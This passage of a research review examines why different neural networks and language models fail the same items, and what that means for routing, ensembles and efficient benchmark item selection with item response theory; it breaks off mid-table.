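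Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, found a similar regularity inside newer networks. They rotated the internal representations of many networks into a common space and scored each image by how closely its representations matched across networks. Images whose representations matched poorly across convolutional networks also tended to match poorly across transformers, a newer architecture. The same was true between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. Scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained networks, so the pattern comes from training.

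*Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested six vision models on images graded as easy, medium or hard on attributes such as occlusion. The models mostly failed the harder images first, and almost all followed this order in more than 85% of cases. The rarest result was failing the easy and medium images but passing the hard one.

### How many layers an image needs

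Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured difficulty inside a finished network. A network processes an image in successive layers, and their measure, prediction depth, is the layer at which its answer is effectively settled. They computed it as follows:

1. After each layer, take the network's internal representation of the image and find the 30 training images with the most similar representations.
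2. Let those 30 neighbours vote on the class.
3. Find the earliest layer from which every vote, through to the last layer, matches the network's final answer.

If even a vote among the neighbours in raw pixels gives the final answer, the depth is 0. The measure does not use the correct label, so a wrong answer can also have a low depth.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four small-image datasets. Prediction depth was consistent across seeds, and it agreed better between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional networks, than between VGG16 and a plain network without convolutions. They suggest that similar images are hard for similar architectures. Accuracy may also help explain the closer agreement, since the two convolutional networks each classified 83% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the plain network only 59%. On average,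 the networks learned images with low prediction depth earlier.

Prediction depth helps separate errors that other networks share from errors that they don't. Networks tend to agree on images with a low depth, even when they are wrong. Some of these images look like another class, such as a bird flying against a blue sky that resembles an aeroplane, and a second network will probably give the same wrong answer. Answers to images with a high depth depend much more on the seed and the choice of training images, so even a retrained copy of the same network may disagree.

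Models also seem more likely to keep a wrong answer when other models share it. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered images that a model had got wrong. In one of its two settings, the model kept its wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three quarters of the models from other groups had given the same answer, and 27% if at most a quarter had. In the other setting, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison did not control for the model's confidence, which may explain part of the gap. Still, asking a model again about a slightly altered image seems less likely to expose an error that other models share.

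### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 published ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. The error consistency calculated from these averages is about 0.6. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. If errors were independent and all images were equally hard, both shares would be practically zero.

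Researchers had used the same ImageNet test images for years to choose between models, which should have favoured models that happened to suit those images, but new test sets showed little sign of this. Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why, and shared difficulty helps to explain it. If a test set happens to contain too many easy images, the scores of all similar models rise together, so testing another model adds little risk of a misleading result. Mania and colleagues asked how many models one could test on 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the true accuracy. The standard calculation gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for the models' similarity gives about four times as many. The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent,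 though they acknowledge that real models don't quite meet it.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, then ran a controlled version of the comparison by training variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They usually changed one factor at a time, such as the optimiser, learning rate, seed, data order or architecture. Error consistency was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than allowing small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic. All 13 types of network classified the same 48.2% of the 50,000 validation images correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. The paper calls these images "trivial" and "impossible" respectively.

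They repeated the analysis with 11 models chosen to be different from one another, including a transformer, a recurrent network, a network hardened against adversarial images, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. This time 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible, allowing for one model as an exception in each case. Most of the differences between the models could only come from the remaining 42.5%.

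These two groups of images are enough to produce most of the measured similarity. The 13 variants averaged 69% accuracy. If all images outside the two groups were equally hard, the Eckhardt-Lee formula from the previous section would still give an error correlation of about 0.57 for these variants, compared with the observed 0.7.

When Meding and colleagues removed both groups from the test, error consistency fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs of models. Near-copies would have kept agreeing on the remaining images, so the fall suggests that the agreement came mainly from the images. But the fall overstates how independent the models are, because removing images on which all the models agree lowers the measured agreement by construction. With only two models, it would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models, but still present.

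Meding and colleagues also checked the two groups against people's judgement. They showed participants pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a neural network. Participants chose correctly 81.4% of the time (chance is 50%), with individual scores from 72% to 89%. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 images. Average model accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object class and 37% on those without one. It was 61% on images with a normal presentation and 34% on those with a very odd one. But the number of object classes in an image correlated with model accuracy at only −0.37, and no single feature they asked about explained the groups.

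Models may fail some "impossible" images only because the labels are wrong or incomplete. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a model that names a different object in the picture counts as wrong. About 6% of the validation images have an incorrect label. Meding and colleagues found that these errors had little effect on the impossible group, and their second experiment gave the same results with and without the mislabelled images. Wrong labels can matter more in smaller tests built from ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) compared such tests with a re-annotated ImageNet, using images on which two very different models agreed. Its estimated error rates for the derived tests were 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as for ImageNet. Anyone collecting images that all models fail should therefore check the labels first.

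Studies from 2026 have found the same core of universal failures in more specialised images. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten types of model on classifying the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each point. The gap in overall score between the best and worst architectures was about 11 times the variation between seeds. Yet in one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes. The overlap between two models' errors averaged 0.47 across all ten models and 0.54 among the four strongest, though these had quite different designs. Replacing a model with a better one of another type can therefore improve the average result without fixing the errors on the hardest items.

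*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model in the study misclassified the same 823 images of skin lesions. If all images had been equally difficult, there would have been between zero and about three such images. The study also used dermatologists' assessments of the same cases and attributes the shared errors to ambiguity in the images. If experts misjudge an image too, a differently built model is unlikely to help, and a doctor may need a further test instead.

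### Noisy scores and a few telling images

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score an image's difficulty, such as its average error during training or the number of times a network learns it and then forgets it. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of these scores on CIFAR-10, using 40 training runs of the network ResNet-20. The scores mostly measure the same thing. One common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation among them, and every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6.

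The score of any one image is much less dependable. Scores for harder images varied more from run to run, and averaging five runs did not remove the variation. Between two such averages, the typical image moved by 3% to 10% of the ranking, depending on the score. When Kwok and colleagues divided the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% switched halves. The area under the margin was among the more consistent scores. It is the average gap during training between the probability the network gives the right class and the highest probability it gives any other class. A tester who has trained or queried a model only once can therefore say with some confidence which group of images is hard, but not exactly where one image ranks.

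Newer scores may be more consistent between runs. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.95 between a single run of its score and the average of five runs, but that average includes the single run. If all pairs of runs are about equally similar, 0.95 implies a correlation of about 0.88 between two separate runs, so individual images could still change rank considerably.

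Kwok and colleagues also looked for images whose difficulty depends on the architecture, by testing whether each image's average score differed between two architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. They then used the scores of the eight images most sensitive to architecture to tell whether an unlabelled network was a VGG-16 or a ResNet-20. For most types of score, this method was correct for all 20 new runs of each architecture. It was less accurate with eight random images, and no better than guessing with the eight least sensitive ones.

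Kwok and colleagues conclude that only a minority of images have a difficulty that does not depend on the model. This can be consistent with the large trivial and impossible groups that Meding and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Meding and colleagues recorded whether trained networks classified new images correctly. Kwok and colleagues recorded how networks learned their training images, and used at least 20 runs per architecture, enough to detect small differences. Two architectures may learn an image at slightly different speeds but both classify it correctly by the end of training.

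### Learners with less in common

Most of these experiments use closely related networks. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared a wider range of models, from a support vector machine (an older method that is not a neural network) to a classifier built on RegNet, a very large network trained on a billion Instagram images. They measured how well each model distinguished pairs of broad CIFAR-100 classes, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, and ranked the pairs by difficulty.

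The rankings of any two models were positively correlated, so some pairs of classes are harder in general. But the correlation was much lower between the support vector machine and the RegNet classifier than between models of more similar types. Bell and Sagun tried to predict difficulty from the data alone, using the distance between the average images of two classes. That distance explained about 6% of the variation. They infer that nobody can tell what will be hard for a model without training it. But average pixels are a crude summary of a class, and a better measure might predict more. The RegNet classifier and the support vector machine also differed in both training data and method, so the comparison can't show which difference lowered the correlation.

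These results suggest that a developer who wants a checker with different blind spots will need much more than a new seed or a variant of the same architecture. However, the most different learners in these studies, AdaBoost on raw pixels and the support vector machine, are of older and generally weaker types.

### From images to language models

The experiments show that difficulty comes from the data and the learner together. Shuffling the labels removes the common order without any change to the network, and switching to AdaBoost on the same photographs largely removes it. These experiments cannot show that large language models behave alike for the same reasons. In most of the image experiments, the networks learned from one known dataset, and the researcher chose what to change. Language model developers train on overlapping text collections that they rarely publish in full, and they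 change the architecture, the data and the later stages of training all at once.

Some of the results make shared difficulty among language models plausible. Hacohen and colleagues' networks learned images in a similar order even when they were trained on separate samples of the same kind of images, so the same questions might be hard for two language models trained on different documents. They also found a common learning order in text, but only with 100 copies of one small network that sorted programming questions into 20 topics, a much narrower task than answering open questions.

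Saha and colleagues compared 12 language models from four families. The texts that the models represented alike, and those they represented differently, were broadly the same across families, but the agreement was only moderate between very different models and varied more than it did for images. The scores describe the models' internal representations, not whether their answers are right. Two models could represent a question in much the same way and still answer it differently, so measuring how much language models' errors overlap requires comparing their answers.

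## Records of many language models answering the same questions

Leaderboards are public rankings of models by test score. Some also publish every model's answer to every question, so researchers can compare errors across hundreds of models without running them. Kim and colleagues used two such records. One comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and contains 349 open models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covers 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions.

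Same-answer agreement averaged 0.42 on the Hugging Face questions, where guessing evenly among the wrong options would give 0.13. On Helm it averaged 0.60, against 0.33 for guessing. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm were above the guessing level. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the two averages are closer, at 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for Helm.

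A few pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which probably contains the other's language component, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between those two models. When one of them was wrong, asking the other for a second opinion would have added almost no information.

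They then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 0.066 and a shared base architecture 0.076. If both models were two standard deviations more accurate than average, the regression predicted 0.146 more agreement, slightly more than for a shared developer and a shared architecture combined. On Helm, a shared developer added only 0.022, while a pair one standard deviation above average in accuracy gained 0.135. The full set of features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

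Among newer models, too, sharing a developer raises the correlation between errors only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models from nine providers. On a mix of easier tests, the error correlation averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, when models judged whether claims were true or false. Choosing a second model from another developer therefore reduces the overlap in errors, but most of it remains.

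### Similarity rises with capability

Goel and colleagues examined the link with accuracy more closely, using 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and two sets of questions, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. They divided the models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. Staying within a band avoids comparing very strong models with very weak ones, and leaving out pairs from the same developer keeps similarities within a model family from driving the result.

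CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have fewer questions and so give noisier estimates. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, but a third measure, which compares the models' answer probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

Similarity might rise with capability because strong models fail only hard questions, and all models behave alike on hard questions. Goel and colleagues tested this by sorting the questions into five bands, based on the share of models that answered them correctly, and measuring similarity in each. Similarity hardly changed between bands, apart from a slight increase on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. However, the check averages over all five bands, so it doesn't directly show that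 similarity rises with capability among equally hard questions. It also estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, which already reflect any blind spots the models share.

Faulty answer keys could produce a similar trend without any shared mistakes. As models improve, their real errors become rarer but the faulty keys stay, and two good models will both give the correct answer that the key counts as wrong. Suppose that 5% of four-option questions have a wrong key, a little below the share of incorrect labels in ImageNet. Suppose also that the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two equally accurate models would then produce these scores:

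| How often each model is really right | Same-answer agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 78% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.28 |

This probably accounts for little of what Goel and colleagues saw, because their models got many questions wrong. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger ones, scored 51% on a filtered version of MMLU-Pro. It may explain more on Helm, where scores were higher and accuracy had a stronger effect in the regression. It will also matter more as models improve if researchers keep comparing them on old tests.

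### Questions that every model fails

Someone who has many models to choose from needs to compare them as a group rather than in pairs. Companies increasingly send each question to whichever model seems best suited to it (routing) or have several models vote. Chen studied how much these methods can help, using 67 models from 21 providers. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest public models in June 2026.

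The limit comes from the all-wrong rate, which Chen writes as β. On an item that every model fails, each answer on offer is wrong, so a router or a vote that returns one of those answers must be wrong too. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 1 − β. A perfect router, which picks a correct answer whenever one exists, reaches exactly that. The most it can add to the best single model is

maximum gain = (error rate of the best model) − β

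The bound does not cover a system that writes a new answer after reading the others, since the new answer may be right when all the old ones were wrong.

Error correlations between pairs cannot reveal β. Chen proves this with an example of three models that can be written out as two sets of four items:

| | Models that fail in set 1 | Models that fail in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | None | A, B and C |
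| Item 2 | A and B | A |
| Item 3 | A and C | B |
| Item 4 | B and C | C |

In both sets, each model fails half the items and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as independent models would, so every pairwise error correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in set 1 and 25% in set 2, so a perfect router would score 100% on set 1 and 75% on set 2.

A low all-wrong rate also does not mean that a majority vote will do well. If the items are true-or-false claims, the vote gets only item 1 right in set 1, which has the higher ceiling, because two models fail each of the other items. In set 2 the vote gets three of the four items right.

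Chen measured the all-wrong rate on several kinds of question. The intervals are wide because the counts are small.

| Test | Models | Items that all failed | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
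| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |

On the first mathematics test, the best single model scored 83.6%, and a perfect router could have scored 94.8%. On the science test, the best model scored 84.6%, and a perfect router would have scored 100%. The average error correlation was 0.53 in mathematics and 0.27 in programming, but programming had the higher all-wrong rate. Programming's smaller pool of models may be part of the reason, because adding a model can never raise the all-wrong rate.

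Chen trained several routers on an easier mix of tests, and the best achieved 9% of the gain a perfect router would add, with an interval that included zero. When GPT-5-mini was given a description of each model's strengths and asked to choose a model, it picked the best overall model every time. Majority voting did worse than routing. Across all 455 trios of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on the easier mix, and 10 points less on a harder test. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

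Chen also tested whether ordinary correlation between models could explain the number of questions that all the models got wrong. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together on the first mathematics test, predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of questions. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval: 1.7 to 3.4). A version that used a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. An earlier version of the analysis gave a ratio of 32 because it used the wrong kind of correlation, an error that Chen documents and corrects.

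The gap was absent for two models and grew as Chen added more. This would happen if every model fails the same small block of questions and failures on other questions are less closely linked. The coding agents' 419 shared inputs and the "impossible" ImageNet pictures were similar blocks.

### The same questions without options

The science test stands out in the table, and Chen suspected that the reason was its format rather than its subject. Chen tested this by removing the answer options from questions on the same test and asking 18 models to answer in their own words. Five model judges compared each answer with the reference answer and decided by majority whether it was correct. No judge graded its own answers, and ties counted as wrong.

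Complete results exist for 79 questions. In multiple-choice form, each question received a correct answer from at least one model, but in free-response form, 10 received no correct answers (12.7%, with an interval of 6.2% to 22.0%). Among the 11 models that were tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% on multiple choice to 51% on free response, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

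Guessing explains much of the difference. On a four-option question that no model can answer, a model that guesses evenly is wrong 75% of the time. If the guesses are independent, 18 models will all be wrong on such a question 0.6% of the time, and 52 models about three times in ten million. Because at least one model in a large pool will nearly always guess correctly, an all-wrong rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that some model knows each answer, and a perfect router would be choosing lucky guesses that no real router could recognise.

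All the models in a pool are more likely to miss the same question when the pool is small. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 multiple-choice questions from the same science collection, and all four missed six of them. Four models guessing at random would all miss a question 32% of the time. However, the models made many of their shared errors with high confidence. On questions that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models both got wrong, their average confidence was about 0.85 and 0.78 on a scale up to 1. The evidence that they chose the same wrong option more often than chance was weaker. One comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

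Guessing can also create false matches, because models that favour the same answer letter will give the same wrong answers without sharing any belief about the subject. Ali removed this effect by rotating the options and counting a question as right only if the model got it right in every position. Ali then traced the little that remained to two pairs of near-duplicate models and one small model.

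The size of Chen's format effect is uncertain. The multiple-choice result came from 52 models and the free-response result from 18, and a smaller pool has more questions that every model gets wrong. The free-response rate also depends on how the judges' decisions are combined, from 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough to 24.1% if all must approve. But the questions without complete results were harder than the rest, so including them would probably have raised the rate. The direction of the effect seems secure, and it matters because most work people give models has no list of options.

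### Wrong keys, strict graders and unanswerable questions

As with the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, an item that every model fails may simply have a wrong answer key. On free-response tests, models may also fail an item because the grader accepts only one way of writing the answer.

In Chen's data, an early grading program that looked for the first letter in a reply misjudged one verbose model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to grade everything again. The corrected program still compares mathematical answers automatically. The best model's score of 83.6% on competition mathematics seems low for 2026, which suggests that answer formats or limits on reply length may have caused some of the failures on the 17 problems that every model got wrong. The programming result is less likely to be distorted in these ways. Chen kept a problem only if the grader accepted a known correct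 solution, which left 63 of 140 problems, and allowed three times the official running time because the models wrote in Python, a slow language.

Some questions may have no answer that a model could work out. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six AI systems on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling based on date and time of birth. All six missed the same 204 of 2,492 four-option questions, or 8.2%. The share missed by all six was 4.6% for questions about the rules of Bazi and 13.2% for questions about particular people's charts. It was 21.9% for questions about careers and family relations, higher than the 17.8% expected if all six guessed at random.

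Some of the chart questions ask what happened in a person's life. If birth dates do not determine careers, knowledge of Bazi will not give the recorded answer. A language model wrote and checked the answer key, and experts did not fully review it. Li and Huang say that the answers alone cannot distinguish missing knowledge from rival schools of interpretation, ambiguous wording or a faulty key.

Their study also shows that a test maker's choice of questions affects the all-wrong rate. The original set had 3,000 questions. Li and Huang removed 508, including 477 that all six systems had answered correctly and one that all six had missed. This raised the all-wrong rate from 6.8% to 8.2%, though the systems' answers had not changed. All-wrong rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even when the models are the same.

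### Forecasts, job applications and long tasks

Models also share errors on tasks other than exam questions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The differences correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. They also simulated 20 firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If each firm ranks applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants get no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent.

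*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training raised the average slightly, to 0.78.

Both correlations overstate how far the models share mistakes. When the same human rating is subtracted from two models' scores, anything unusual about that rating affects both differences. Similarly, if a forecast's error is defined as the gap between forecast and outcome, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even though their only fault is a lack of information. The simulated hiring result measures agreement rather than error, since some applicants may suit none of the jobs.

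There is less evidence from long tasks, which are closer to how people now use the strongest models. An agent may work for hours on a task and be scored only as pass or fail, so the records show whether two agents failed the same task but not whether they made the same mistake.

The available records suggest that difficulty is strongly shared across models. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the one-parameter IRT model to agents' results. For a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the fitted model gave the success a higher predicted chance of success 93.7% of the time. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it was measured on the same results used to estimate the model's parameters, and it partly reflects differences in ability between agents.

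*CWE-bench* (2026) used the same kind of model for 250 computer security tasks, each of which every agent attempted four times. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. It estimates that the strongest agent would succeed less than half the time on each of 66 tasks, with an interval of 48 to 78 tasks.

A task may appear hard because it is broken. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* warns that its difficulty estimates may partly reflect whether a task is feasible, how strict its tests are, and noise. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites evidence that flaws in widely used benchmarks can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100%.

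METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a collection of tasks that could help separate difficulty in general from difficulty for models. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and knows or has estimated how long each takes a skilled person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for an agent's chance of success:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

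Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to Chen's. The formula resembles the two-parameter IRT model, but uses human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from the agents' failures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes the same connection to IRT.

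Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty in practice, which this formula doesn't account for. The blog post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* calculated how far success on each task deviated from the formula's prediction, averaged over two Claude models and two GPT models. It tried to explain these deviations with features of the tasks, including three chosen in advance as the most promising, but the first results were discouraging. The average doesn't show whether the Claude and GPT models deviate from the prediction on the same tasks. Correlating the deviations across the two companies' models would show how much difficulty they share beyond what human working time predicts.

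### Why the errors converge

Difficulty alone cannot explain why models on the leaderboards choose the same wrong answers. If models lacked the knowledge and guessed evenly among the options, they would miss the same questions, but their wrong answers would match only at the chance rate. A common falsehood in their training text could draw them to the same wrong option, but so could a good distractor, which is a wrong option that the test writer included to tempt people. For example, the options for a calculation question may include the result of an obvious mistake that both people and models make.

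The questions can't explain why some pairs of models agree more than other pairs of similar accuracy, because every pair faces the same questions. Shared developers and base architectures explain part of the difference. Tieman and Markou also used how differently two models write to predict shared failures. They measured this on 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the tests. Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the average partial correlation was a modest −0.22. Common training data could produce both the similar writing and the similar errors, as could distillation, which is training one model on another's output.

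These pair effects are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. In the Hugging Face regression, an average pair with no shared developer or architecture still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both missed, about 27 points more than guessing would produce. A shared developer added fewer than 7 points. Most of the agreement therefore needs an explanation that applies to models in general.

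Training data is a strong candidate explanation, since developers draw on much the same public text, and the later stages of training may add to the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests, than among base models. They suggest that developers use similar collections of instructions. In a small comparison that supports this, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, from different developers, was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones.

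The same comparison included a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and tuning, because the Mamba and transformer versions of Falcon remained fairly similar. But a change of architecture may reduce shared errors more than they suggest. In all four comparisons with Llama and Mistral models, the Mamba version was less than half as similar to the outside model as the transformer version was. For the tuned versions and Llama, CAPA was 0.07 with Mamba and 0.17 with the transformer. One Mamba model is too few to settle the matter, however, and the two Falcon models may also have differed in accuracy.

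Distillation is harder to observe because developers seldom disclose it. Leaving out pairs of models from the same developer does not rule it out, since a company can train on a competitor's output. Distillation, a common base model or some other undisclosed link could explain why the Google and Writer models are nearly identical, and their answers are not enough to tell which.

Kim and colleagues suggest that models may also make the same errors partly because they represent text in similar ways. Other researchers have found that different models' internal representations of text are similar enough to translate from one model to another. It remains unclear why they are similar. It could be because the models were trained on the same text, or because any good model of the same world ends up with much the same structure.

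Leaderboard records cannot show which of these accounts is correct. Stronger models usually have more data, more parameters and newer tuning, so a regression on accuracy combines the effects of all three. The wrong answers provide some clues about individual items. If they vary widely between models, the question is probably just hard for them. If nearly all the strong models give the same answer, marked wrong, and the weak ones do not, it is worth checking the answer key before concluding that the models share a false belief. If an expert confirms the key, the remaining explanations are that the option is tempting or that the models learned a falsehood from their training data. Asking the question again without options can help distinguish the two.

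## Choosing and checking test questions with other models' results

Full tests take a lot of compute to run. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) cite a model that took 4,200 GPU hours to evaluate on HELM. Earlier models' results on each question may save much of that compute by helping evaluators choose a smaller set of questions, and they can also help find questions with wrong answer keys. Both uses depend on the new model resembling the earlier ones.

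### Picking the most informative question

Educational examiners developed adaptive testing, in which each answer determines the next question. With language models it works like this:

1. Fit the two-parameter IRT model to the known models' results, which gives every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a.
2. Start with a guess at the new model's ability θ, such as the average of the known models.
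3. Run the item with the greatest Fisher information at that ability.
4. Update θ according to whether the model got the item right.
5. Go back to step 3, and stop when the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Fisher information measures how much one answer to an item narrows down the ability estimate. In the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

where P is the chance that a model of ability θ gets the item right. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item tells most about models whose ability equals its difficulty. If a model is almost certain to pass or to fail, its answer adds little. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

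Here are three invented items.

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.49 | At θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.024 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.048 |

A test that starts with an ability estimate of 0 runs item X first. Suppose the model gets it right. If abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate rises to about 0.49, and the harder item Y becomes the better of the two remaining items.

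The last column is for a much stronger model, with an ability of 3. It gets item X right 98.9% of the time, and the item gives less than a twentieth of the information it gave at an ability of 0. To bring the standard error down to 0.3, a tester would need about 20 items like X for a model of ability 0, but about 450 for a model of ability 3. Even item Z, which separates models poorly, gives more information than X at this ability. A test whose items all suit weaker models therefore gives little information about a much stronger one, however carefully the tester chooses among them.

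### Savings on familiar kinds of model

Two methods from 2024 pick one small set of items and give it to every model. Anchor Points groups items that have similar patterns of results across the known models, runs one item from each group and weights its result by the group's size. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) adds IRT to this approach and reports that 100 chosen items are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions.

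Fluid Benchmarking, a method Hofmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows the adaptive steps above instead. They calibrated the items separately for each test on their 102 leaderboard models, then used the method to track six other open models through training, with 61 to 94 saved versions of each. Most of the six had about 7 billion parameters, and the largest had 65 billion.

The results were judged by how well a model's rank on one test predicted its rank on another test of the same ability. The table gives the average error in the predicted rank.

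| Items per test | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty items chosen adaptively by Fluid Benchmarking did slightly better than 500 random items scored by plain accuracy. Much of the gain came from scoring with item response theory (IRT), which takes account of which items a model got right and also works with randomly chosen items. Adaptive selection mattered more for reducing how much a model's score varied between successive checkpoints. With 100 items, this variation was 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for IRT scores on random items and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking (lower is better). The tinyBenchmarks set of the same size scored 30.5, worse than random items.

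Adaptive testing also allows evaluations to stop early. Hofmann and colleagues evaluated one model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, throughout its training. They stopped each evaluation once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, which took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied IRT to a larger pool of 41,871 items from 11 tests, but with results from only 12 models. They used neural networks to estimate four parameters per item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate and a ceiling on how often even a very able model succeeds. Their method correctly predicted whether a model would get an item right in 80% of cases, compared with 72% for the best conventional way of fitting the same formula. They also report that when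 they used their method to select items for smaller tests, those tests ranked models more in line with human preferences.

Twelve models are few for this purpose, since each item's four parameters are estimated from at most 12 right-or-wrong results. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But every subset used the same 12 models, so the check can't show whether another set of 12 would give similar estimates.

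### When the new model is stronger

Zhang and colleagues tested how well such methods work on new models. They compared 11 methods on 19 tests, with complete results from at least 84 models for each test. Each method used 50 results from a new model to estimate its score on the whole test. In one setting, the new models were chosen at random from the full collection. In the other, the known models were the weaker half of the collection and the new ones were the top 30%, which is closer to a developer's situation with a new release.

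The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | 50 items, new models chosen at random | 50 items, new models stronger | 200 items, new models stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
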